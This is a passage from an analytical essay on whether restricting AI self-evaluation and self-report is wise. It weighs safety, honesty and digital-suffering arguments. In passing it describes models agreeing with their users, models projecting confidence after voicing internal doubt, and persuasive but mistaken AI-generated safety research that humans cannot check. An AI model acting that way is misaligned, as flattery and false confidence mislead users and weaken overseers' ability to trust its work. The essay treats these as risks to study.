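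A different objection is that better self-evaluation would make AI systems safer. The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* argues that language models lack many of the habits people use to catch their own errors. The main risk it describes is that people will rely on AI systems for AI safety research and accept persuasive but mistaken work that they can't check themselves. Better self-evaluation could reduce such mistakes, make models less likely to agree with their users, and help them avoid actions they would reject on reflection. The essay stops short of recommending work on these skills, because they would also make AI systems more capable and could speed up their development.

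Ji and colleagues want metacognition to let models act on their own doubts, but current models often fail to do so. The essay cites a test in which several models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a confident final answer. It also cites an experiment in which prompting models to use the kinds of thinking associated with success on similar problems, including metacognition, hurt performance almost as often as it helped. The safety argument is therefore mostly about what self-evaluation could become, and an advocate of the restriction could say the same about the risk of consciousness.

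An advocate of avoiding self-evaluation could also argue that safety requires someone or something to catch the errors, and a model from another family is often better at this than the model that made them. This argument is strongest when an outside checker can understand and test the work. It is weaker for long research projects, where the checker may share the model's blind spots, and for facts where the model's uncertainty shows only in its own activations.

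Training a model never to mention doubt could also make it less honest. If the network carries a signal that its answer is probably wrong, users will still read a confident answer unless some other system adds a warning. A ban on self-report would remove one source of evidence about the model. Such reports are weak evidence about experience, since a model can learn to write them from human text. But one strategy for preventing digital suffering depends on people having reliable access to what such systems experience, and the ban would make that access harder to develop.
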